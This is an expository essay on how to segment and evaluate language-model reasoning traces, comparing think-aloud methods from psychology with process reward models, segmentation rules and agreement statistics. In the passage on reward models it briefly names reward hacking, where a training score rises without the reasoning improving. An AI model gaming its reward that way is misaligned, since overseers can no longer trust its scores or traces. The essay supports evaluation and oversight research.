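# Choosing the unit of analysis when evaluating long reasoning traces

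## Think-aloud transcripts, model reasoning traces and the unit of analysis

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers use traces in training, mostly by rewarding a model when its trace ends in a right answer, and safety researchers read them for clues to what a model is doing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes both uses and discusses how much an outside reader may infer from the text alone. Anyone who checks a trace, by hand or with another model, has to decide how much text each verdict covers. This unit of analysis can be a clause, a sentence, a paragraph or the whole trace. Psychologists who record people thinking aloud have had to make the same decision for decades, so their methods are a natural starting point.

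The choice of unit changes the results. The invented trace below shows a calculation of how much money a theatre takes if it has 24 rows of 36 seats, 150 seats stay empty, and each ticket costs 5 dollars. Its sentences are numbered in parentheses.

> (1) The theatre has 24 rows of 36 seats, so I need 24 times 36. (2) I can split 24 into 20 and 4. (3) 20 times 36 is 720, and 4 times 36 is 124.
>
> (4) Adding those gives 720 + 124 = 844. (5) So the theatre has 844 seats. (6) With 150 seats empty, it sold 844 − 150 = 694 tickets.
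>
> (7) Wait, let me check the multiplication. (8) 4 times 36 is 120 + 24 = 144, not 124. (9) So the theatre has 720 + 144 = 864 seats.
>
> (10) Taking away the 150 empty seats leaves 714 tickets. (11) At 5 dollars each, that makes 714 × 5 = 3,570 dollars. (12) The theatre took 3,570 dollars.

A reasoning trace has twelve sentences in four paragraphs. Sentence 3 contains a slip, sentence 8 corrects it, and the final answer is right. A reader who marks sentences and counts only fresh mistakes finds one bad sentence in twelve, an error rate of 8 per cent. If the same reader marks paragraphs instead, one in four is bad and the rate rises to 25 per cent. A reader who treats the whole trace as one unit and judges it by its answer finds no errors.

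Sentences 4 to 6 carry the wrong number forward, and researchers who label steps for training disagree about how to label such sentences. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw that arose in that step, so only sentence 3 is incorrect. Under the rule in *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on a mistake is incorrect, while a step that corrects the mistake or makes an error-free new start is correct, so sentences 3 to 6 are all incorrect. Sentence 7 is hard to label under this rule because it neither builds on the mistake nor corrects it, though the paragraph containing it is clearly correct.

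*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) splits text at full stops and semicolons and labels everything from the first mistake onwards as negative. This makes ten of the twelve sentences negative, including the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the same ten negative labels for a different reason. It argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined after an error, so labels should apply to prefixes, meaning the trace from its start up to a given step. The ten prefixes that include sentence 3 all contain an error.

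| Labelling rule | Bad sentences (of 12) | Bad paragraphs (of 4) | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the step where a mistake arises is bad | 1 | 1 | bad |
| A mistake spreads until a step corrects it | 4, with sentence 7 unclear | 2 | unclear |
| Everything from the first mistake onwards is bad | 10 | 4 | bad |
| Only the final answer counts | does not apply | does not apply | good |

The answer to "Is this step sound?" also depends on the unit. Sentence 4 is true as arithmetic, because 720 plus 124 is 844. Paragraph 2, which contains it, ends with the wrong number of tickets, so it is unsound as a unit. Sentence 3 is half right, and splitting it at the comma would give one sound step and one unsound one. A report of "one error" in this trace therefore means little without the unit and the labelling rule used.

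### Why psychologists accept speech as data

A verbal protocol is a transcript of a person saying whatever comes to mind while working on a problem. Experimenters use it to infer the steps the person took. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted these transcripts, and behaviourists dismissed them along with introspection, the older practice of having trained observers describe their own minds.

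Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposes that people who think aloud put into words part of what they are attending to at that moment, drawn from the few items they can hold in short-term memory. On this account, speech is data of the same kind as a reaction time or an eye movement. It has no special authority as evidence about the mind, and psychologists still have to build a model of the thinking that would have produced the words.

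The theory predicts that saying aloud what is already in verbal form leaves the thinking unchanged, while putting an image into words may slow it down. Asking people for reasons can change their thinking, because they must produce information that the task did not call for. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, found shorter solutions than people who did not. The theory also predicts gaps in what people report, because practised skills leave few intermediate results in short-term memory and people under a heavy mental load tend to fall silent. The finest processes that memory records last about a second or two, so a unit shorter than that would have nothing to capture. The psychologist Karl Duncker had already advised in 1945 that researchers should trust what a protocol contains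 but be careful about drawing conclusions from what it leaves out.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend 24 times 36 as a warm-up exercise. Their examples of what people say include "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see" and "seven twenty". Most of these fragments mark an intermediate result. To get 4 times 36, a person multiplies 4 by 6, carries the 2, adds it to 12 to make 14, and has 144. Anyone who forgets the carry gets 124, the figure in sentence 3 of the theatre trace. The written trace shows only this wrong product. A coder with a spoken protocol might also notice that the speaker never said "carry the 2", although by Duncker's rule the silence would not prove that the speaker forgot it.

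### From transcript to verdict

Getting from a transcript to a claim about the thinker takes four steps. Segmenting, which content analysts also call unitizing, divides the text into units. Coding gives each unit a category or a score. Aggregating combines the codes into one figure, such as a count, a mean or a minimum. The last step is to draw a conclusion about the person or the model from that figure. For the theatre trace, an overseer might split the text at full stops, mark each sentence by whether it introduces a new mistake, find that eleven of the twelve sentences are sound, and conclude that the reasoning is mostly reliable. If the overseer took the minimum of the same marks instead of the mean, the trace would fail.

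Psychologists often decide part of the segmentation before participants speak. *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026) describes reading studies in which participants say what they are thinking after every sentence. Several coders then sort each response into categories such as paraphrase, prediction or comment on one's own understanding, and resolve disagreements by discussion. Comprehension researchers usually work with clauses, propositions or sentences, though they can also use paragraphs. Van den Broek warns that the choice of coding scheme largely determines which phenomena a study can detect. Michelene Chi's 1997 guide to verbal analysis likewise lists segmenting as a separate step before coding.

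The whole procedure has to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeating it gives the same result, whether with another coder or with the same coder on another day. Validity is the degree to which the result means what the researcher takes it to mean. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the two separately in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and used language models to turn each transcript into a graph of the moves the player considered.

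To check reliability, two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand. They agreed with each other more closely than any of seven language models agreed with them, though the best models came close. To check validity, the team compared the people who thought aloud with 60 others who played without instructions to do so. Those who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for the others. They also solved 49 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud slowed the players without changing how they searched, something that agreement between coders could not have shown.

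In the same study, hand coding 50 transcripts took more than eight hours, while a model coded all 4,947 in under two hours for 74 dollars. To code model traces, overseers often use one of two kinds of model. A process reward model, or PRM, is trained to score each step of a solution and not only its final answer. The version in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* takes the problem and the trace so far, and estimates the probability that an error has already occurred. "Step" has no agreed general meaning, so the rule used to segment the training data determines the PRM's unit. A model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for marking a text. The prompt specifies the unit, so an overseer can easily change it. The overseer also chooses the judge's context window, meaning how much surrounding text it may read while it marks one unit. Developers can use either kind of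 score as a training reward, but they risk reward hacking, in which the score rises without the reasoning improving.

### Where the comparison with speech holds and where it fails

Traces do resemble think-alouds in content. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps of model text by a scale of thinking skills that teachers use. Evaluating made up 18.8 per cent of the steps in reasoning traces and only 5.4 per cent in the polished solutions that followed them, where remembering and applying accounted for nearly three quarters. The trace keeps the checking and second thoughts that a finished solution drops. (These percentages are shares of steps, so a different segmentation could shift them.)

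Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared human and model reasoning more directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 human think-alouds and 450 model traces on the same 30 problems, and used GPT-4.1 to code both sets for 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification and backtracking. Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces, and largely the same elements were associated with correct answers in both sets. An evaluator using a scheme based on research into human thought will therefore find plenty to code in a trace.

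Traces are written, though, so they lack the pauses that a coder with a recording can use to judge where one thought ends. The coder has only the punctuation and line breaks that the model wrote. Traces are also longer. The median in Li and colleagues' data was 475 words for models and 326 for people, a modest gap on problems that needed no expertise, but a trace on a hard mathematics problem can run to tens of thousands of words. In their 1998 paper, Ericsson and Simon point out that writers can criticise and refine a thought before anyone else sees it, and that people who explain themselves to others tend to shift to more orderly strategies. The theatre trace, with its full sentences and its "so I need", is closer to an explanation than to "fourteen".

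Training widens the gap between think-aloud transcripts and reasoning traces. Wurgaft and colleagues paid their players ten cents for each solved problem, but a session of about half an hour hardly changes how a person talks. Developers reward models for right answers over a great many traces, and this can change the wording. One consequence is that models tend to sound less muddled than people when they go wrong. Li and colleagues scored logical coherence from 0 to 2, and the human average, adjusted for length, was 1.81 in correct transcripts and 1.02 in incorrect ones. For models the difference was only 0.18, so a coder who relies on muddled reasoning to find errors will miss more of them in traces. A lack of checking was a better sign of error, since verification of individual steps was 71 per cent lower in the models' incorrect traces. However, GPT-4.1 both did the coding and judged which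 answers were correct, so some of the pattern may come from GPT-4.1 itself.

Research on language models also lacks a theory as settled as the account of human memory that Ericsson and Simon used to connect words with thought. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) discusses proposals to use the length of a trace as a measure of effort, much as psychologists use response times, and cautions that a difference in length need not reflect a difference in the mechanism under study. Ericsson and Simon's memory theory applies less well to models than their general attitude, which treats the words as something to explain rather than as authoritative in themselves.

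In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared model text with student speech one utterance at a time. They used 630 utterances from ten students who thought aloud while working out chemical quantities in a tutoring program. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce the next utterance, given either only what the student had just said or that plus the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

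The researchers scored similarity of meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The model's utterances scored 0.16 against the students' real ones, and 0.19 with the extra context. They were also much closer to the preceding context than the students' own next utterances were, by 0.22 in the first condition and 0.44 in the second, and they were far wordier. After one student said "Two atoms", the model produced a multi-step solution to the whole problem. Each counted as one utterance, but the student's was a fragment and the model's was a complete argument, so equal numbers of units did not mean equal amounts of reasoning. The sample was small, with ten students in a single subject. GPT-4.1 was also imitating a novice rather than solving a problem itself, so the study is better evidence about how models write than about reasoning traces.

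It also shows that a model's predictions can be reliable without being valid. Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that a student would get the next step right, and ran each condition twice. The two runs correlated at about 0.77, but the predictions barely correlated with what the students did next. Giving the model more context raised that correlation only from 0.03 to 0.10, and increased its overestimate of success from 33 to 47 percentage points. When the model gave a right-or-wrong verdict instead, its runs agreed more closely, at 0.85 to 0.88, but the verdicts were no more informative about the students. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, was similarly overconfident.

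## Where to draw the boundaries between units

Borchers and colleagues treated each utterance as one unit, however long it was. Another rule would have divided the same words into quite different units. Researchers who analyse speech decide both how large a unit should be and what marks its boundaries. People who evaluate model traces often choose only a delimiter and accept whatever unit size results.

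### Size and edges in transcripts of speech

Chi's guide to verbal analysis lists units from fine to coarse: proposition, sentence, idea, reasoning chain and episode. The theatre trace contains all of them. "4 times 36 is 124" is a proposition, a single claim that takes up half of sentence 3. Sentences 2 and 3 express one idea, multiplying in two parts. Sentences 1 to 5 form a reasoning chain from rows of seats to a total. The check in sentences 7 to 9 is an episode, a stretch of activity with its own purpose.

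Chi distinguishes boundaries based on surface features, such as syntax, pauses or equations, from boundaries based on meaning, such as where one idea ends and the next begins. A program can find a full stop, but finding the end of an idea requires understanding the text. Unlike speech, model traces also come with the probability the model gave each word, and some of the methods below place a boundary wherever that probability drops.

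Chi's main principle is that the size of the unit must match the research question. An overseer needs units about as small as a proposition to find arithmetic slips in the theatre trace, but something closer to an episode to find out whether the model checks its own work, because the model says "Wait, let me check the multiplication" and only sentence 8 shows that it did.

Some questions need no segmentation. Chi allows a researcher to search a protocol for the thing of interest and leave the rest undivided, so an overseer could search a trace for every remark that someone may be testing the model. To report a rate, the overseer also needs a denominator that doesn't depend on where the remarks occur, such as the number of sentences or thousands of words. Geisler and Swarts illustrate this in *Segmenting the Data*, a chapter on preparing text and talk for coding, which distinguishes comprehensive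 units, which cover every word, from selective units, which cover only certain stretches. They cut a travel article in front of every modal expression, such as "should" or "can't". The segments ran from 4 to 106 words, and each held one modal by construction, so the number of modals per segment couldn't show how frequent modals were. When they divided the same passage into clauses instead, they could report five modals in 25 clauses.

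### Cutting by rule before coding

Geisler and Swarts segment the whole data set with an explicit rule before coding it. Many qualitative researchers do both at once, so a coder has to decide where a topic begins and ends while also deciding what the topic is. Geisler and Swarts argue that this makes coders diverge. When the text is segmented first, coders who disagree are still judging the same stretch of text. Percentages also become easier to interpret. "20 per cent of the talk concerned fashion" is informative if the units are of similar size, but much less so if one excerpt is a few sentences long and another is two pages.

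One useful rule divides the text into t-units, each made up of a main clause and any subordinate clauses attached to it. The analyst finds the next verb with a tense and its own subject, and starts a new unit at that clause if it could stand alone. This gives fourteen units in the theatre trace. Sentence 1 splits at "so", and sentence 3 splits at "and", which puts the false product in its own unit. The only doubtful case is whether "Wait" in sentence 7 counts as a separate unit.

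With a rule like the t-unit rule, Geisler and Swarts expect two people to disagree about where to cut only through tiredness or inattention, and they see no need to measure agreement. That may be too hopeful for mathematical traces. The rule depends on finding verbs, but a model will often put "720 + 124 = 844" on its own line, where the equals sign acts as the verb and the rules of English grammar don't cover it.

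Analysts can sometimes replace a judgement with a rule. Geisler and Swarts describe a study of humour in which the researcher first defined a joke as a set of comments organised around one target. Coders needed a lot of interpretation to apply that definition, so the researcher redefined a joke as a comment that made the audience laugh. Anyone can apply the new rule, but it leaves out jokes that nobody laughed at. Replacing "a thought" with "the text between two blank lines" similarly increases reliability but reduces validity, and the gain is much easier to see than the loss.

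When no rule can locate the boundaries between units, Geisler and Swarts still divide the text by rule first, then use coding to find the boundaries. For a reasoning trace, a researcher could divide the text into sentences, have coders label each sentence with the line of argument it belongs to, and join neighbouring sentences that share a label. Because the coders all label the same sentences, the researcher can check their agreement as with any other code.

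They also illustrate what happens when the unit does not fit the phenomenon, using the example of a coder who sorts a stream of passing pets into cats and dogs. If each unit holds only part of an animal, coders guess, and their guesses differ. If a unit holds both a cat and a dog, the coder needs a tie-break, and a rule such as coding every unit with a cat in it as "cat" undercounts dogs. Labelling a step bad whenever it contains an error undercounts corrections in the same way, because a model often corrects an error within a sentence or two of making it.

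### Rules that use only the text

The most common rule for model traces is to cut at blank lines. *ConfSpec* (2026) defines a reasoning step as a span of tokens (words or pieces of words) that ends in two line breaks, on the grounds that current reasoning models already format their traces this way. The rule needs only the text, gives the same result every time, and works while the model is still writing. *ConfSpec* depends on that last property because it speeds up reasoning by having one model draft a step and another verify it, and both have to stop where the step ends. The paper also describes each step as a semantically coherent logical transformation, but a blank line does not guarantee that.

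Geisler and Swarts class paragraphs as typographical units, which they call relatively meaningless because many writers start a new paragraph when the old one looks long enough. They recommend such units mainly for drawing samples. Models may place breaks more consistently than human writers do. In *TRACES*, a method for stopping a model once it has its answer, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) observe that several families of models put line breaks between thoughts without being told to. They split traces at line breaks, chiefly because most other researchers do.

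In their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, traces averaged 14 steps on school word problems and 469 on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The average AIME step was 28 tokens. A "paragraph" in such a trace is usually no longer than a sentence, so an overseer who chooses paragraphs as the unit, hoping to judge whole arguments, will mostly get single remarks.

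Splitting a trace at blank lines can break up a sentence, partly because models set equations apart. Suppose a model writes "The number of seats is", then a blank line, an equation, another blank line, and "which is more than I expected". The split produces an unfinished sentence, a bare equation, and a comment on something in another unit. None of the three is wrong, but a judge who saw only one could hardly tell whether it was right.

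Code is harder to divide into units than mathematics. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that successive lines of a mathematical derivation often follow its logic, whereas program logic is nested. The line that opens a loop has no value until the reader knows what the loop contains. Scoring every line adds noise and splits syntactic structures, while scoring whole functions loses most of the detail a PRM is meant to provide. They report that PRMs penalise valid partial steps only because the code was divided at an awkward place.

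Sentence splitting avoids some of this. A program cuts the text at full stops, or at full stops and semicolons, as in the study of irrelevant context discussed earlier. A crude splitter also cuts at the decimal point in 3.5 and after abbreviations. Even a good one divides an inference that runs over several sentences, and Belkhiter and colleagues reject sentences as steps for mathematics for this reason. In the theatre trace, the conclusion that there are 844 seats depends on sentences 1 to 4, so a judge who reads only sentence 5 cannot check it.

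Researchers can compensate for small units by giving the coder more context. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) divided 330 traces on mathematics problems into 78,955 segments of about a sentence or a clause, roughly 239 per trace. They had GPT-5.5 label each segment with one of six roles, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work, and gave it the full trace as context. The context was necessary because the same equation can be a new deduction in one place, a known fact in another and a repetition in a third. The study is a useful precedent for this approach, although its labels describe only what a segment does, not whether it is correct.

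Another approach is to cut at words that signal a turn in the reasoning. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, examined 50 model answers by hand and found that steps tended to begin near words such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait". Their program skips the opening of the finished trace, where the model usually restates the problem, then cuts at the start of each sentence that contains a word from a list of these markers, provided the previous cut is far enough away. The distance rule prevents very short steps when several markers occur close together.

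They cut only at the start of a sentence because they later have the model answer from each cut, and a trace that broke off in mid-sentence would make a poor starting point. To find out what a step contributed, they have the model answer several times from the cuts before and after it and compare the accuracy.

Marker words are a surface feature used as a proxy for meaning. Analysts of speech use them too. Geisler and Swarts note that speakers often mark a change of topic with "OK" or "well". In reasoning traces, "wait" and "but" usually signal a change of direction, so a cut before them tends to separate two lines of thought. "So" and "thus" usually introduce a conclusion, and a cut before them separates the conclusion from its premises. "So" also appears in phrases like "so far" and "so many", where it isn't a marker. A model can also move from one calculation to the next without any marker,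 in which case the program will treat the two as one unit.

### Boundaries from the model that wrote the trace

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, look for boundaries in the model's own uncertainty. Their method needs the trace and also the probabilities behind it. For each token sᵢ in the answer to a question q, they take the probability that the model gave to that token in view of everything before it:

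cᵢ = p(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

They then collect these values over many sampled answers and choose a threshold τ so that 2 per cent of tokens fall below it. Every token with cᵢ < τ becomes a breaking point. The rationale is that a model is less certain at real decision points, and that an evaluator should look there.

Liu and colleagues take the 2 per cent from Daniel Kahneman's popular account of human thinking, which they cite for the share of thought that is deep. This is a weak basis for a technical setting that has a large effect. A threshold that catches 2 per cent of tokens produces, on average, one cut every fifty tokens, so it fixes the average size of a step in advance. The model's uncertainty determines only where the cuts fall and which traces receive more of them.

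The cuts fall in places that no human coder would choose. In the mathematics data, 29 per cent fell on conjunctions and 21 per cent inside mathematical expressions. Only 2.7 per cent fell on line breaks, because the model usually predicts the end of a line with high confidence. In the paper's worked example, 3 × (1 + 1), the model's confidence drops at the value of 1 + 1, in the middle of the expression. In the theatre trace, a cut would probably fall just after "4 times 36 is", leaving a unit that begins with "124" and runs into the next paragraph. Belkhiter and colleagues object that this method often splits equations.

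The results look more sensible for programs, where 80 per cent of the cuts fell in comments, although comments made up only 19 per cent of the tokens. Most of those comments were plans for the lines that followed. Cutting there separates one plan from the next, which is closer to how a person would divide a program than cutting at every line.

Dividing programs into steps instead of single lines also makes training data cheaper to label. To label the data for their process reward model (PRM), Liu and colleagues had a model continue the solution eight times from each step boundary, and marked the step good if any continuation reached a correct answer. The programs averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 steps, so each took about 46 continuations on average, instead of the 115 needed with a boundary at every line.

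It is less clear whether the PRM needs these particular boundaries. Liu and colleagues tested it on choosing the best of 64 candidate solutions, scoring each candidate either at its low-confidence tokens or at five random positions. The version built on a Llama model was right 90.45 per cent of the time with low-confidence positions and 90.22 per cent with random ones. The version built on a Mistral model did slightly better with random positions, at 86.96 per cent compared with 85.82 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the PRM generalises well to new positions. It also suggests that, after training, where the cuts fell hardly mattered for ranking whole solutions. The test does not cover the harder task of finding the faulty step.

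Their description is also slightly ambiguous about which step the uncertain token belongs to. In one sentence it may start a new step, but a little later it ends the old one. The difference moves each boundary by only one token, but it determines whether a score at the end of a step comes just before or just after the uncertain token.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) tried a related signal, entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Cutting wherever entropy rose above 0.672, a threshold from earlier work, made the steps far too short, so the researchers added a minimum step length of 200. A minimum that high prevents many of the uncertain tokens from producing a cut, so it largely determines the unit size. For their own system they preferred to cut at blank lines, which they considered better at keeping a paragraph's logic whole.

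Methods that place boundaries using a model's uncertainty need values that do not appear in the trace, so a second team could not reproduce the boundaries from the text alone. Many commercial developers do not release these values, or even the raw trace. These methods could also divide the same sentence differently for two models that wrote it, which complicates comparisons between models.

A developer can instead ask the model to write a tag whenever it begins a new step, and a program can then split the trace at the tags. This appears to divide the trace by meaning without extra labour, since the model marks its own steps. Belkhiter and colleagues object that the tags lengthen the trace and that models place them unreliably because their original training did not prepare them for the task. Another concern is that having to mark steps may change what the model writes, much as Ericsson and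 Simon found that asking people for reasons can change their thinking. An overseer who wants to evaluate a model's ordinary reasoning would have to rule out this effect first.

### A second model as segmenter

A second language model can read a finished trace and divide it by meaning, keeping an equation with the sentence that introduces it or treating four sentences as one inference. Yue and colleagues decided against this approach because another model would add its own uncertainty. A segmenting model may also change the text, which splitting at delimiters cannot do.

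Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, address this in the instructions they gave to GPT-5.4. They wanted to compare traces from a model before and after reinforcement learning, training that rewards it for right answers. GPT-5.4 had to return a list of segments s₁ to s_N, and joining the segments in order had to reproduce the trace T exactly:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N = T

Every character must appear in exactly one segment, copied verbatim. The segmenter must divide the text without summarising it, and the instructions require segments that are "not cleaned up, not shortened", so filler and repetition stay in. The segmenter must also continue past the first final answer, since models often state an answer and then check it, and it must accept a trace that breaks off in the middle of a calculation. A separate field holds a short paraphrase of each step's conclusion, which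 leaves the original text unchanged.

The theatre trace shows why such strictness is needed. A segmenter might correct sentence 3 to "4 times 36 is 144" while copying it. No judge would then see the error, and the correction in sentence 8 would look like needless repetition. A segmenter that dropped "Wait, let me check the multiplication" as filler would remove the clearest sign that the model was checking its work.

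Telling a model to copy the trace exactly as it divides it into segments does not ensure that it will, but a program can check by joining the segments and comparing the result with the trace. Another option is to number the sentences and ask the model only for the numbers of those that begin new steps. A program then splits the trace, so the model doesn't copy any text, but a new step can no longer begin in the middle of a sentence.

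An exact partition preserves the text of the trace but doesn't guarantee that the cuts are good. One segment containing the whole trace is an exact partition, and so is a separate segment for each character. The only guidance Pardinas and colleagues give GPT-5.4 on the size of a step is to use its judgement.

That freedom affects what Pardinas and colleagues can conclude. On AIME problems, the two models' traces had similar numbers of steps, but after training the steps in correct answers were about 35 per cent shorter. They infer that the model had learned to express each step more concisely. They may well be right, but a segmenter that tends to return a similar number of pieces for any trace would produce the same pattern when the traces get shorter, even if the model had dropped some steps.

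They also report that non-productive steps, which only repeat what the trace has already established, fell from 21.4 to 14.2 per cent. Their instructions let the segmenter either attach filler to a neighbouring step or make it a separate step, and only separate filler steps can raise that percentage. Repeating the analysis with a fixed rule, such as one step per sentence, would show how much either result depends on how GPT-5.4 divides the traces.

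### Three rules applied to the theatre trace

Blank lines divide the theatre trace into its four paragraphs. The marker rule cuts before sentences 5 and 9, which contain "so", and before sentence 7, which contains "wait". Sentence 1 also contains "so", but it already opens the trace. To draw boundaries by meaning, a coder can label each sentence with the quantity it helps to work out (seats, tickets or takings) and join neighbours with the same label, as Geisler and Swarts's advice suggests.

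| Rule | Units, by sentence number | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 | 4 |
| Marker words | 1–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–12 | 4 |
| Quantity sought | 1–5, 6, 7–9, 10, 11–12 | 5 |

Splitting at blank lines and splitting at marker words both give four units, with one new mistake in the first, so both rules would lead to the same report of "one bad step in four". But the two rules share only one boundary, the one before "Wait", which the third rule also has. Researchers who compare only the number of units would miss this difference, so some measures compare the positions of the boundaries.

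Splitting at the blank line after sentence 3 separates the two products from sentence 4, which adds them. Sentence 4 begins "Adding those", so a judge who sees only the second paragraph cannot know what "those" refers to. Splitting at marker words keeps sentence 4 with its inputs but puts the conclusion, "So the theatre has 844 seats", in the next unit. It also leaves the calculations of seats, tickets and takings together in the last unit, because the model used no marker between them. Sorting by quantity keeps the whole inference about seats together, but the units are very uneven, with five sentences in one and only one sentence in each of two others.

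Small settings also affect where the boundaries fall. If the marker rule also required at least three sentences between cuts and worked from left to right, it would cut before sentence 5, skip "Wait" as too close, and cut again before sentence 9. Sentences 5 to 8 would then form one unit containing the wrong total, the wrong number of tickets and the correction, so a judge would need a tie-break to label it.

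The quantity rule also leaves some boundaries open to judgment. Sentences 7 and 8 check a multiplication, and sentence 9 recalculates the seats. The table labels all three "seats", but a coder who considered checking a separate activity would separate 7 and 8 from 9. Because the coder labels each sentence individually, a second coder can see the disagreement in the labels for sentences 7 and 8 and dispute it.

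### Whether a step needs a general definition

Zheng and colleagues see the trouble with boundaries as a sign of a deeper problem. They write that researchers have no principled way to tell where a logical thought begins and ends, and that most PRMs rely on line breaks or other fixed delimiters, which often conflict with the flow of the reasoning. Step definitions also don't carry over between subjects, so developers have to devise new ones when they move from mathematics to code.

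In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because it found a fine-grained step hard to define in general reasoning. Developers have trained many PRMs since then, and most handled the difficulty by adopting a convention for what counts as a step. In 2026, Belkhiter and colleagues still found no consensus on the definition.

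Chi's principle suggests that part of this complaint is misplaced. If the right unit depends on the question, we shouldn't expect one definition of a step to serve every purpose, and researchers who study human speech have managed without one. They do expect a researcher to say what question the unit serves, and much trace research is weak by that standard. "Most other papers use it" explains why a team split traces at line breaks, but it gives no reason to think that errors, checks or plans come in pieces of that size.

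The complaint applies more strongly to PRMs than to human coders. A researcher with a new question can recode a transcript, but a PRM keeps the unit of its training data. It is then used to rank answers, guide a search and reward a model in training, and each use may call for a different unit size. Zheng and colleagues propose that models should learn to mark their own atomic units of reasoning with special boundary tokens. If a model learns this from human-annotated examples, the annotators still need a rule for placing the boundaries. If it learns from a reward, it will put boundaries wherever they raise the score, which may not be where one thought ends and another begins.

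## Measuring whether two segmentations agree

Two coders who divide a trace by judgement will not always cut in the same places, and if each labels their own units, their labels are hard to compare. Suppose one coder treats sentence 3 of the theatre trace as a unit and marks it wrong, while another treats sentences 1 to 9 as a unit and marks it right because the model corrects the slip before the end. The coders may agree completely about the arithmetic and differ only in how much text they judged, but a table of their labels would show a disagreement about correctness.

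Two segmentations can also have similar labels but different boundaries, or the reverse. *TutorTrace* (2026) classifies what students do while they learn to program with an AI assistant. Its annotators generally agreed on what a student was doing, but their start and end times for each activity differed by 2.3 seconds on average. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found the opposite pattern. An expert reader, who had also devised the coding scheme, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

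Shvets used kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to measure how well the reader's attempts matched. Kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only from 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. Three families of language models did not show this gap consistently. The study had only one human reader, so it can't show that people in general are more consistent about boundaries than labels, but a score combining the two would have hidden the difference.

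Researchers who study traces often fix the segment boundaries in advance, so they don't have to measure agreement on them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three model judges labelled sentences already separated by a program, so their kappa of 0.72 measures agreement only on the labels. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which represents traces as networks of steps, tested whether human annotators agreed on the type of each step and on the links between steps. Neither test shows whether a second coder would have divided the text in the same places.

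### Comparing the number of units

In 1950 the psychologist Harold Guetzkow proposed an index for the reliability of unitizing. If coder A finds n_A units and coder B finds n_B, the index is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

U = |n_A − n_B| / (n_A + n_B)

The index divides the difference between two coders' unit counts by their sum. Coders who find 12 and 8 units get 4/20, or 0.2, and coders who find the same number get 0, the best possible value. The index takes seconds to calculate and doesn't require a record of where either coder placed the boundaries.

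Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, objects that Guetzkow compared only the number of units, which does not show what the coders were counting. In a passage of 20 clauses, for example, coder A might cut after every even-numbered clause from 2 to 18, and coder B after every odd-numbered clause from 1 to 17. Each makes nine cuts and ends up with ten units, so Guetzkow's index is 0 even though the coders share no boundaries.

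A high value means the coders found very different numbers of units, so they must have cut in different places. One may be marking propositions and the other whole ideas. A low value rules out only this kind of mismatch.

### Comparing positions and correcting for chance

A stricter comparison treats every gap between neighbouring clauses as a separate decision to cut or not to cut. The 20 clauses have 19 gaps between them. Coders A and B agree at just one, the last, where neither cuts. Cohen's kappa compares this observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that two coders would reach if each made their usual number of cuts at random:

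κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is 1/19, or 0.053. Each coder cuts at 9 of the 19 gaps, so by chance we would expect both to cut at (9/19)² of the gaps and neither to cut at (10/19)². These sum to a P_e of about 0.501, which gives a kappa of −0.90.

A value this far below zero is worth investigating, because careless coders would score near zero. These two seem to be following opposite rules. Perhaps A attaches every linking clause to the unit before it and B attaches it to the unit after it. If so, adding one line to the instructions could remove most of the disagreement.

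Correcting for chance matters even more for long traces. Suppose a trace has 1,000 possible boundaries and each coder marks ten of them, with none in common. The coders agree at the 980 positions that neither marked and disagree at the other 20, so their raw agreement is 98 per cent. A coder who marked nothing would agree with either of them 99 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99², or 0.9802, which is slightly more than the coders achieved, so kappa is about −0.01.

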